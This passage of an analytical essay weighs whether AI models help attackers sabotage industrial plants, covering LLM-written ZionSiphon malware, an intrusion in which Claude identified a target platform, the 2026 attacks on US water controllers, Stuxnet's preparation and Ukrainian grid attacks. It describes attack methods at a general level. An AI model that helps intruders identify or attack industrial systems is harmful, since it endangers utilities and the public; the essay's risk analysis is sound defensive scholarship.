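Cary and Cebul envisaged an attacker stealing operating data from a plant, most likely from its historian, training a model to imitate the process, and rehearsing the attack on the model. Researchers had already built such a model of a small water-treatment testbed from historian data alone. This would shorten the work of learning how a plant behaves, and attackers who trusted their rehearsals might attempt more operations. But they would still need to get the data out, write code for the plant's equipment and place it in the right part of the network, and they would also need to know machine learning. Cary and Cebul therefore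 thought that the method would help only states already able to attack industrial systems, and that it would raise the level of technical skill required.

An LLM is a very different tool because a company has already trained it and anyone can use it by typing a question. It also writes code, and writing code was one of the obstacles Cary and Cebul listed. The early public cases don't match their expectation about who would use AI. The Monterrey attacker was capable enough to break into a series of government networks but showed no industrial skill. The developers of ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, showed very little industrial skill.

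Cary and Cebul's expectation that machine learning would not remove the need for industrial expertise has held up better so far. Attackers without that expertise have used AI to approach industrial systems, but neither the Monterrey intrusion nor ZionSiphon harmed a plant.

Nobody outside a few governments can know whether skilled attackers have gained more from AI than weak ones, as the forecast predicted. Gambit could reconstruct the Mexican campaign because it recovered many of the attacker's materials. A capable intelligence service would try not to leave such materials behind, and fast16 stayed hidden for about two decades. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers, so the lack of public examples of experts using AI against plants is only weak evidence that they don't.

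### From recognising a plant to harming it

Critics reply that recognising a target takes much less knowledge than harming it. Claude could identify the platform at Monterrey because it was a commercial product with published documentation. No published document describes how a particular waterworks connects its pumps, which safeguards it has fitted, or how its staff respond to an alarm. A model can't have learned these details in training, and a confident guess about them may be wrong.

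Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, by the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie, who led the company's work on Triton, describes the malware of that name as a poor attempt to generate OT malware with an LLM. The program was supposed to check that it had reached a desalination plant by looking for certain software and files, but all the names it looked for were fictional, and Wylie thinks an LLM probably made them up. The files containing the settings it was meant to alter don't exist either. The code reflected little or no knowledge of desalination, and its attempts to communicate with industrial equipment were unrealistic.

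Wylie says that ZionSiphon would have achieved nothing of consequence even without the mistake that made it delete itself, which other analysts had noted would take only a small correction to fix. To make it work, the developers would have had to research water treatment and the specific plant they meant to attack. He estimates that this would have taken months and probably required a break-in at the plant to collect the information. The case is therefore better evidence that engineering knowledge is scarce than the self-deletion error alone would suggest.

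Some people in the industry took ZionSiphon as evidence of the opposite. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems* that AI had cut the development of ICS malware "from months to days" and that ZionSiphon showed where this was leading. He relied on Darktrace's finding that one of the malware's sabotage functions was complete, but according to Dragos's analysis that function was useless. AI may well have reduced the time it takes to write something that looks like industrial malware, but not necessarily the time it takes to write malware that works. Dragos also had less to gain from playing the threat down, although Wylie does direct readers to the company's report on more capable groups.

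The reply also has a weakness, because whoever wrote ZionSiphon apparently had no information from inside a plant, so the model had to invent it. Newer models are also considerably more capable than those available when Dragos examined the malware in March 2026. At Monterrey, the model was inside a real network, consulted real documentation and made a correct identification. But the attacker never reached the control system, so the case doesn't show whether a model could have worked out how the process behaves or what would damage it. Tests on simulated industrial networks come closer to answering that question.

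The reply is also about planned damage to a particular plant. It is much less reassuring about equipment that is easy to misuse, such as the supermarket refrigerators, because misusing it takes little engineering that a model could get wrong.

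## The view that exposure and intent matter more than expertise

The third explanation is that owners have left some industrial systems open to the internet, and anyone who reaches them can do harm without engineering knowledge, for example by switching off a pump. On this view, such attacks have been uncommon because few people had a reason to carry them out and the states best able to do so have held back. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint applies the same reasoning to AI in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026): "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there."

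If this view is right, attacks should become more common when hostility rises, even if attackers gain no expertise. They should also fall mainly on exposed equipment. The 2026 attacks on American water utilities are the best available test of these predictions.

### The Iranian-affiliated campaign

On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and five other agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They warned that a group affiliated with Iran had been interfering with internet-connected controllers since at least March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy organisations. The attackers tampered with the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their displays. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

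There was a precedent in a campaign against American sites that began in November 2023. A group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, compromised at least 75 devices, many of them through a controller with a built-in display. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an attack before the April advisory forced a water system to temporarily stop pumping at one station and run by hand.

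The agencies updated their advisory on 22 July to report that the attackers had copied programs out of controllers and then changed or deleted parts of them. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site the altered program kept running the process but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The agencies do not report any broken machinery. The changes they describe were to controller programs, and making them is easier than defeating a separate safety instrumented system.

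### The wave of late July

A second wave began four days after the update, when attackers targeted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers had locked operators out of their controllers, and some utilities could no longer monitor or command the equipment. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The same day, CISA (2026) reported a "significant increase" in such attacks.

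*Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026), by the security company LevelBlue, collects what individual towns had disclosed by 3 August. Braham, Minnesota, was the worst affected. The attackers disabled the controls of its well and treatment plant, and the town temporarily relied on the water in its tower and asked residents to use less. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but staff ran them by hand and the water level was not affected. South St. Paul also used contingency procedures and maintained service. In Michigan, attackers had hit nine systems by 1 August, and all nine kept operating safely.

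The reported numbers grew over the following weeks. According to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*, the FBI received reports from at least a dozen states. In late August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's headline gives the figure as 100 utilities, but a single utility may have several exposed systems. The figure also counts targets whether or not the attackers achieved anything. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so even if each exposed system belonged to a different one, the attackers targeted fewer than one in a thousand.

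### How serious the attacks were

Accounts of the damage conflict, sometimes even when they draw on the same official statement. Abdullahi's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* also report CISA's August findings, but they make the attacks sound worse than SecureWorld does.

| Account | Date | Severity |
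|---|---|---|
| FBI and EPA | 30 July | Some attacks degraded water operations, with flooding and loss of pressure |
| LevelBlue | 3 August | Boil-water notices and long spells of manual operation, but no confirmed harm to water quality in Minnesota |
| CISA, according to SecureWorld | 27 August | No significant disruption |
| CISA, according to Abdullahi | 27 August | Some operational disruptions |
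| TechRadar | 27 August | Boil-water notices and manual operation |
| SecureWorld's own interpretation | 27 August | Largely reconnaissance and attempts to gain access |

These accounts are mostly compatible. CISA was judging a national wave, in which low pressure in a few towns for a day or so may not count as significant, whereas the FBI and EPA were describing what happened to the worst-hit victims. SecureWorld's interpretation is harder to defend, because someone who disables the controls of a town's treatment plant, as happened in Braham, has gone well beyond reconnaissance. On the scale used for other attacks, the wave's effects range from nuisance to disruption. None of these accounts describes lasting damage to equipment.

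### Who was responsible

The US government blames a group affiliated with Iran for the campaign in the April advisory. It was slower to blame anyone for the late-July wave. SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but officials had not announced this as a finding. LevelBlue noted that the attackers had targeted different controller models from those in the advisory. That could mean that the same group had widened its search, or that someone else was using similar methods.

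On 23 July someone got into the drinking-water station of Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec. A municipal employee noticed soon after and restored normal operation. The pro-Russian group Z-Pentest claimed the attack, and the municipality confirmed that it had happened but not who did it.

Some analysts were less cautious. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". The newest evidence came on 30 November in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), in which Unit 42, working with Siemens, attributed a sustained campaign against exposed water and energy systems in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers. It also described the group's progress from defacing displays to manipulating safety controls. Geller (2026), in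 *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, presented this as a new campaign by the hackers behind the earlier water attacks, but much of the activity matched what the agencies had described in July.

Unit 42's work strengthens the case that CyberAv3ngers carried out the campaign described in the advisory. It is weaker evidence about the late-July wave. Iran was probably responsible for that wave, but the public evidence consists of timing, similar methods and what officials have told reporters.

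### How much the attackers needed to know

According to the FBI and EPA, how badly an attack affected a utility depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what the device supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. These factors all concern the victim. The list doesn't include the attackers' understanding of water treatment, which they don't need in order to lock out an operator.

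The agencies also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims. An attacker who found one of these networks could look for others like it, much as the supermarket attackers could reuse what they had learned about refrigerators. This supports the exposure view, because the same small amount of knowledge was enough to attack many towns.

General knowledge of controllers was also easy to find. LevelBlue found a legitimate training course on common industrial controllers, with practical examples from wastewater treatment, circulating on a criminal forum. This suggests that a beginner could learn the basics without an AI model, though the example comes from a vendor and doesn't show that any of the July attackers took the course. The FBI and EPA warning doesn't mention AI.

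However, the attacks took more preparation than their simplicity suggests. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of the Unit 42 research, reports that the group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. The government's list of servers goes back to January 2025, more than a year before the first disruption the agencies have dated. The group apparently needed no custom malware. It seems to have prepared mainly to reach many manufacturers' controllers from servers that were hard to trace, and there is little sign that it studied particular waterworks.

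The site where attackers overrode the safe limits is an exception. To remove a process's protection while keeping it running, an attacker has to work out what the program's instructions do, which is close to the process comprehension that Green and colleagues described. The attackers had copied the program from the controller, so they could take their time studying it. Exposure had given them knowledge of the site as well as access, but they still had to understand the program.

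### What the annual counts can show

If lack of motive is the main reason destructive attacks are rare, deliberate sabotage should increase during conflicts. The annual totals from Ginter and colleagues give this some support. The overall total fell in 2025, which the team attributes mostly to a drop in ransomware, but attacks by states and hacktivists doubled to 14. Unlike most criminals, these attackers want physical consequences. At least five of the 14 attacks were clearly linked to Russia's war in Ukraine.

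These numbers are small, and the category is broad. One incident, in which satellite navigation jamming ran a container ship aground, did not involve industrial controllers. Two others fit the exposure view well. Hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant, both through controls that the owners had left accessible from the internet.

How many attacks there appear to be depends heavily on what the analysts decide to count.

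| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosso and colleagues | 2010–2020 | Incidents in two databases in which the attackers themselves caused a physical effect | 25 |
| Ginter and colleagues | 2024 | Deliberate attacks with physical consequences, including precautionary shutdowns | 76 |
| Ginter and colleagues | 2025 | The same | 57 |
| Kaspersky ICS CERT | Second quarter of 2026 | Incidents at industrial organisations that the victims confirmed, whatever the effect | 163 |
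| CISA | July 2026 | Exposed US water systems that attackers targeted, whatever the effect | More than 100 |

Ginter and colleagues count only public, deliberate attacks with physical consequences, and only when the whole team is confident of the facts. They regard their total as an underestimate. It excludes the attack on Polish wind and solar sites because the power stayed on. It also excludes attacks on shops, so the supermarket attacks of 2026 would probably not qualify. Braham would count under the same rules, but most of CISA's 100 systems would not. The team would also have to decide whether the Minnesota attacks were one incident or several.

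The totals are weak evidence about the attackers' expertise. For 65 per cent of the 2025 incidents, public reports had too little detail to show how the attack affected operations, and the team has stopped tracking those effects. The figures don't show how many of those attackers accessed a controller or how many understood it.

### The argument from restraint

States that can damage a rival's infrastructure have reasons not to. The rival may retaliate, perhaps with bombs. An attack also uses up the access that made it possible, because the victim will find the intruders and remove them. A government may therefore prefer to keep its access for a war or a crisis, when the damage would justify the risk of retaliation and the loss of access. Until then, the rival has to take the possibility of an attack into account. If this is how states reason, a decade without such attacks shows that deterrence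 worked and is no evidence that destruction is difficult.

Ginter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering cost. An expensive attack tool loses its value once defenders have studied it, so a state's hackers will use the cheapest method that works. Ginter and colleagues therefore infer that states almost certainly have greater capabilities than they have shown.

The best-known example of access held in reserve is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. KTVZ's *America’s small-town water systems are global cyber targets*, a 2024 opinion article, says the FBI confirmed that the group had infiltrated communications, energy, transport and water infrastructure to prepare for future attacks. Ginter and colleagues report that the United States used such a capability for a military purpose in 2025, when a cyberattack kept Iran from launching anti-aircraft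 missiles while American planes bombed its nuclear sites.

The argument is plausible but hard to test, since a state that is holding back looks from the outside much like one that can't carry out a destructive attack. Finding intruders in a network shows that they have access, but not that they have built an attack that would work on the machinery, which is a separate stage in Assante and Lee's model.

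Iran's attacks in 2026 come closest to testing this view. The United States was at war with Iran, the agencies think the hostilities probably explain the escalation, and hackers affiliated with Iran could command American controllers. The timing supports the claim about intent, since the same kind of exposure had existed at least since 2023. But if Iran had been saving the means to wreck American plants, a war would have been an obvious time to use them. The attackers mostly falsified displays and altered programs, and caused disruption in a few cases. Iran may have feared a worse response, or been holding something back even then. A simpler explanation, which fits the known evidence at least as well, is that it had nothing much more destructive ready to use against these targets.

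Deterrence also applies mainly to governments. Criminals have less to fear from military retaliation, but they seldom make money by wrecking machinery. Hacktivists mostly want attention, and they have little reason to attempt a harder attack when a fairly simple one can get it. LevelBlue points out that disabling remote monitoring at a waterworks, for example, can win them news coverage and a government response.

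### The reply: disruption is not destruction

Supporters of the scarcity view can accept nearly all of this and still object that the water attacks disrupted service but destroyed little. The attackers met the exposure view's conditions, since they could command controllers in many towns and at least some of them wanted to do harm. Yet there are no reports of wrecked pumps or poisoned water, and Braham had its plant working again after a limited period.

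This is the pattern one would expect if attackers lacked engineering knowledge. Locking out an operator works the same way everywhere, so attackers can repeat it across a state in two days. How to break a pump permanently depends on the pump, its protections and what else is connected to it. But the lack of damage could have other causes. Water towers hold a reserve and staff can often work the pumps by hand, which limits the harm from an attack, and the attackers may have only wanted to scare people. Attackers did ruin compressors at the Israeli food plant, which shows that a group with access and intent can do more damage when it understands the equipment.

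The exposure view therefore explains disruption better than it explains destruction. This distinction may be useful to a small town but not very comforting, since a loss of water pressure can make people ill even if every pump survives. The water attacks are a poor guide to the risks at a refinery or power station, where the main fear is an explosion or the loss of equipment that takes months to replace.

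### Where the three views part

All three views can account for what happened in 2026. They give different answers to four questions that the water attacks leave open.

1. What did the years of preparation behind an attack like Stuxnet buy? If they went mainly into understanding the machinery, a cheap source of engineering knowledge could save an attacker much of that time. If they went into gaining access, staying hidden and making sure that the attack would work, it would save much less.

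2. Was the time already falling before attackers had capable AI models? Experience and reusable tools might have shortened the work on their own, in which case a fast attack in 2026 is not necessarily a sign of AI. A sudden drop after years without progress would be better evidence for the AI view.

3. Can AI do the site-specific work? The AI view needs models to work out how one particular plant behaves before it can predict more planned destruction, though not before it can predict more disruption.

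4. What prevents damage once knowledge is cheap? If ignorance has been the main protection, very little does. On the exposure view, owners can still take their controllers off the internet, and most people who could do harm will still have no reason to. A relief valve will also open at the same pressure however much the attacker has learned.

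## Stuxnet: what the preparation was for

Outsiders know more about Stuxnet than about any other destructive attack on an industrial plant, because copies of the malware spread around the world and specialists spent years analysing them. Stuxnet is also the usual example of how long such an attack takes to prepare. How much of that preparation time AI could save depends on what the attackers spent it on.

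The code shows what the malware could do and roughly when its developers were working. Accounts of who they were, who helped them and where they rehearsed come mostly from anonymous officials. Journalists and scholars attribute the operation, reportedly code-named Olympic Games, to the United States and Israel.

### From the first server to discovery

Researchers at the security company Symantec established most of the chronology. In *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues described a version older than any that analysts had examined. They know of other versions that nobody has recovered. In *Revealed*, a 2019 investigation for Yahoo News, Zetter and Modderkolk trace the operation back another year.

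| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The CIA and Israel's Mossad ask Dutch intelligence for help | Unnamed intelligence sources |
| November 2005 | The attackers register a server for communicating with the malware | Technical record |
| 2007 | Iran starts up the enrichment plant at Natanz | Public record |
| November 2007 | Someone submits the first known version to a malware-scanning service, and no antivirus company understands what it is | Technical record |
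| June 2009 | The developers compile the earliest known copy of a second version | Technical record |
| July 2009 | The first version stops spreading, on a date written into its code | Technical record |
| March and April 2010 | The developers compile two updates of the second version | Technical record |
| July 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, announces its discovery | Public record |

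The server registration shows that the project existed in 2005, but not that the malware was ready. The dates in the first version's code are unreliable, so it is unclear when the developers finished that version. At first, they had no working plant to attack. O Murchu told reporters that the developers were at work while Iran was still setting up Natanz, according to Jewish Journal.

The documented preparation for the first version therefore took about two years, or three if the Dutch account is right, and the attackers may have spent part of that time waiting for the plant to open. From late 2007 they were probably running the operation while preparing the next version, so the often-repeated "years of preparation" include years of attacking. ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) reports that President Obama ordered the programme accelerated after he took office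 in 2009.

### Fragile machines and two ways to wear them out

Natanz enriches uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall rotor so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so plants connect many centrifuges in a cascade. At the time of the attack, each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

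The centrifuge rotors run in a near vacuum. Too much gas strains them, and they vibrate as they pass through certain speeds. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, published the most detailed analysis of the attack. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) traces Iran's machines to a European design from around 1970 that the nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole for Pakistan. Iran never made them run reliably. It could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it tolerated constant failures and installed a protection system that isolated a vibrating machine while the rest kept running. The system also released gas if the pressure rose too high.

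The first version of Stuxnet took over this protection system. It trapped gas in the centrifuges to raise the pressure, while showing the control room a recording of normal readings. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the rotors' lives without wrecking them all at once, because the code monitored the machines closely and stopped in time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) supports this interpretation. The first version attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a group, which could have ruined many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

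The second version left the protection system alone and instead changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. Langner writes that it did not replay recorded readings, although it is commonly believed to have done so. Replaying them was less necessary because the speed is normally constant and any display would have kept showing the last normal value. Staff in the centrifuge hall might still have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

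Oddly, the simpler attack came second. McDonald and colleagues infer that the first one had not fully met its makers' goals. Langner offers other explanations, including a change in who was running the operation and a growing interest in trying out cyber weapons for their own sake. He also thinks the attackers had lost their earlier route into the plant.

### Centrifuge engineering and knowledge of Natanz

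Both versions exploited the fragility of centrifuge rotors. According to Langner, specialists had long known about this weakness, and the attackers needed little research to discover it. Running centrifuges well is a rare skill, as Iran's difficulties showed, but governments with nuclear programmes employ people who have it. Langner points out that saboteurs had earlier supplied Iran with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment, and he suspects that the same pool of experts worked on Stuxnet. If so, the attackers had most of the general engineering knowledge before they started, and acquiring it can't account for much of the preparation time.

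Knowledge of the particular plant was much harder to get. McDonald and colleagues found that the first version contained a description of the cascades, including the number of centrifuges expected in each stage, and attacked only if the plant matched it. The malware also identified valves and sensors by the names engineers had given them in their project files. Green and colleagues found that matching such names to the physical process was among the slowest parts of planning an attack. Stuxnet's developers had done much of this matching in advance.

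Langner argues that the attackers could not have learned all this from network traffic and computer settings. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton reaches the same conclusion in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). She argues that engineers pass on much of what they know without writing it down, so stealing files is not enough and someone has to spy in person. She identifies intelligence as the operation's main expense.

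Zetter and Modderkolk describe such a spy. Their sources told them that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company and sent back crucial data. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* adds that the Dutch were also well placed to learn about the centrifuges and the equipment Iran was buying in Europe. The account fits what the code required, but all the press coverage is based on the same investigation, so the repeated reports don't confirm it.

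Langner had assumed that the plant's design was inaccessible, then found that Iranian television had shown the piping, the sensors and even the operator displays. But much of the footage he used dates from 2008 or later, after the first version of Stuxnet had surfaced, and he already knew from the malware what to look for.

Site knowledge also goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner says this would have made the first attack useless. The attackers had to keep learning about the plant for as long as they wanted to damage it.

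### Getting in

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware inside. The first version could spread only through infected controller project files, for instance on a USB stick, so it had to reach an engineer or a computer used for engineering. The second version could also copy itself across office networks and between ordinary computers.

Each copy of Stuxnet's second version recorded the computers it had infected. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010 (McCaney, 2011, *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*). Langner thinks the attackers relied on contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and would eventually connect their laptops to its equipment.

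The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran’s nuclear program* reports that one of Zetter and Modderkolk's sources called the Dutch recruit "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz", and that four unnamed intelligence sources support the story. This needn't contradict Langner, because an insider could have delivered the first version and the attackers could have turned to contractors' laptops after losing their insider. That would also explain why the second version had to spread by itself, but nobody has shown that this happened.

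The new method of entry made the malware's unusual behaviour much easier to notice, because the contractors also carried it to their other clients and it eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers. The first version had gone unrecognised for about six years, whereas an antivirus company found the second about a year after it appeared.

### Software, rehearsal and timing

The software was a technical achievement. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that Stuxnet exploited previously unknown flaws in ordinary software, evaded antivirus programs and contained the first known code for hiding changes inside a PLC. Its two versions are built on such different software platforms that McDonald and colleagues think different developers were involved. However, Langner found that the attackers mostly misused normal functions of the equipment once they reached the controllers.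 Conventional hacking skill helped them reach the plant, but it was not enough to work out how to harm a centrifuge.

The evidence that the attackers rehearsed is thin. Langner infers that they must have tested the malware on a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because the attack was too complicated to rely on untested and an empty centrifuge would respond differently. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges like Iran's. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* said that this account, if true, revealed a large and complex covert operation. No inspector, document or named participant has publicly confirmed the test site, so the evidence for Dimona is weaker than Langner's technical argument that tests took place.

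The first version of Stuxnet acted only after the process had run steadily for weeks and a particular combination of conditions was met. The malware could therefore time the attack without instructions from the attackers, which was essential at a site they could not reach directly. But this also gave them less control. Langner found no function for removing the malicious code from a controller once it was there, so the attackers could not have called off the attack.

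Together, these accounts suggest that the attackers spent most of their effort on understanding one secret plant, getting into it and making sure that a hidden attack would work. They had to understand machinery, as the scarcity view holds, but they already knew the textbook engineering. Someone who knew everything published about centrifuges in 2005 would still have lacked the plant's layout, a way in and a cascade to practise on.

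### What the attack achieved

Langner warns that the outcome at Natanz is unclear, because no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the centrifuge problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. The usual estimate of about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from the number that Iran replaced in late 2009 or early 2010, which the Institute for Science and International Security examined in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*.

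Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway. Officials close to the inspectors told the institute that up to 10 per cent failed in a year. With the roughly 4,000 machines that Langner says were running in mid-2010, normal failures would come to:

4,000 × 0.10 = 400 a year

Losing 1,000 centrifuges within a few months would be far more than normal breakage, so sabotage is a reasonable explanation. But Iran had about 5,000 spares and replaced the broken ones quickly. Its output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher.

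Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from under three months, according to Slayton, to two years, according to Langner. His consultancy, the Langner Group, compares the effect with that of an air strike, which an Israeli military official had expected to set the programme back two or three years. The estimates differ so widely partly because they depend on what would have happened without the attack. Output rose but remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, so Iran might have done better without Stuxnet. It had already been struggling for a long time, however, and might have continued to struggle anyway. Because output rose, a two-year delay is hard to accept without a detailed account of what Iran would otherwise have produced, which Langner does not give.

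Langner nevertheless thinks the attackers chose a limited effect. If they had let the pressure keep rising, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily and installed the spares. Slow, unexplained failures also made the engineers doubt their own competence. If Langner is right, the modest damage doesn't prove that the attackers were unable to destroy more.

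### Lindsay's argument about strong states

By 2013 Stuxnet had become an example in a dispute over whether cyberattacks help the weak against the strong. Many officials and scholars thought they did, because the internet seemed to offer cheap, anonymous ways to hurt a more powerful country. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyberattacks favour the strong. Strong states had used Stuxnet, the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border, against a weaker one, and it was so complex that only organisations with great resources could have prepared it.

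Lindsay concluded that such capabilities slightly increase the advantage of states that are already strong, and that defence is more feasible than people think. He also argued that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working. A government that fears open war has a reason to prefer hidden sabotage, which does less damage but is less likely to start a war. This agrees with the argument that states hold back their worst attacks, although Lindsay puts more weight on the difficulty of carrying them out.

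Slayton counts Lucas Kello and the security specialist Dale Peterson among the writers who drew the opposite lesson from Stuxnet, that attacking is easy. Kello and Lindsay continued the argument in *A Cyber Disagreement*.

One successful operation by a strong state doesn't show that weaker attackers were unable to do the same, since they may have had no reason to try or may have wanted something simpler. Lindsay's claim is most convincing for attacks like Stuxnet, where the target was secret and the damage had to look accidental.

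### Slayton's comparison of costs

Slayton tried to put numbers on the dispute. In Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*|, she defined the balance between a particular attacker and defender by what each stands to gain as well as by what each spends:

Attacker's advantage = (value of attack − cost of attack) − (value of defence − cost of defence)

She summarised the results in Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*|. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, while both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year. To see what this implies, suppose that the attack cost $300 million, the defence cost $30 million and each side valued success at one year's worth of the programme. In millions of dollars:

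(10,000 − 300) − (10,000 − 30) = −270

The attackers do worse than the defenders, but the difference is less than 3 per cent of the value at stake. This is why Slayton thinks neither side's leaders were likely to focus on cost. High costs also may not protect a target, because a determined government may pay them.

She describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Other estimates of the attackers' costs are much lower. The Langner Group put development at around $10 million. Costin Raiu, formerly Kaspersky's director of research, doubted a reported cost of a billion dollars and suggested $20 million, according to a SecurityWeek article quoted in a reader's comment on Graham Cluley's blog post *Stuxnet*.

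Slayton's estimate includes the intelligence work, whereas Langner's is for development. If both are roughly right, writing the malware took at most about a tenth of the money, and most of the rest went to people who gathered information about the plant. That would fit the evidence from the code, but the estimates are too rough to establish it.

### Would a cruder attacker need as much?

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Brandon Valeriano (2017) objected to Slayton's comparison, calling Stuxnet "likely an outlier". Natanz was a hardened and isolated target, so Iran's defences were cheap and the attack was enormous. Slayton replied that an unusual case can be worth studying because it is influential, and that other states also want to achieve physical effects. Her reply justifies studying Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that its costs were typical.

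Langner, who had studied the attack most closely, thought other attackers could manage with much less preparation. He estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes a shorter account of his analysis, in which he attributes most of that spending to the malware's complicated first version. An attacker who wanted publicity would not need to disguise damage as poor workmanship for years.

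An attacker who doesn't need to hide sabotage for years can skip some of this preparation, but usually still has to keep operators from stopping the attack while it happens. Stuxnet's second version dropped the elaborate replay of readings and still probably caused most of the known damage, if Stuxnet caused the losses around the beginning of 2010. But its developers were already familiar with Natanz by then, so its simplicity is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need.

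Other preparation was specific to Stuxnet's target. An attacker doesn't need a spy to reach a controller that its owner has connected to the internet, and equipment for testing an attack on a pump is easier to get than a uranium cascade. Langner accepts that criminals and terrorists could not obtain such a cascade, so he expected them to attack ordinary infrastructure. Many power stations and chemical plants use similar control products, so an engineer who knows one installation knows a good deal about others. Langner predicted that attackers would sacrifice precision to hit many similar sites.

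The attacks on supermarkets and waterworks in 2026 followed roughly that pattern, although they mostly spoiled food and interrupted service. Langner had predicted in 2013 that sophisticated physical attacks would "almost definitely occur" after Stuxnet. The small number since then suggests that he either underestimated the remaining difficulty or overestimated attackers' motive.

To cause planned damage to a protected plant, a cruder attacker would still have to learn what is installed there and how it responds. The attacker could skip the rehearsal, but the attack would then be more likely to do nothing or to be detected before any machine breaks.

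## Attacks on power grids, 2015 to 2025: whether they became faster

Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid at least four times between 2015 and 2022. Sandworm, a group that works for the Russian military intelligence service GRU, was probably behind all four. These attacks are the closest example on record of the same people repeatedly attempting the same kind of industrial sabotage. They also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any gain in speed between them probably did not come from AI chatbots.

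The basic method of causing a blackout is simply to open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that disconnect power lines. They are located in substations, which change electricity's voltage and route it onward, and operators can open or close many of them from a distant control room. An intruder who takes over the control room's software can therefore cut the power. Opening breakers does not in itself damage anything, and crews can usually close them again by hand.

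It is harder to say how long such an attack takes to prepare. Preparation could be measured from when the attackers first enter the company's office network, reach the systems that control the grid, or begin building the attack, and investigators can rarely date all three. Attackers may also sit idle inside a network for months, so the length of an intrusion is a poor measure of how much work they did.

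### Three companies at once, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors move by themselves and open breakers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attackers struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They had also broken into three other organisations without disrupting their operations. CISA's account is based on interviews with staff because the American team that travelled to Ukraine could not examine the technical evidence. The US government has since attributed the attack to the Russian state.

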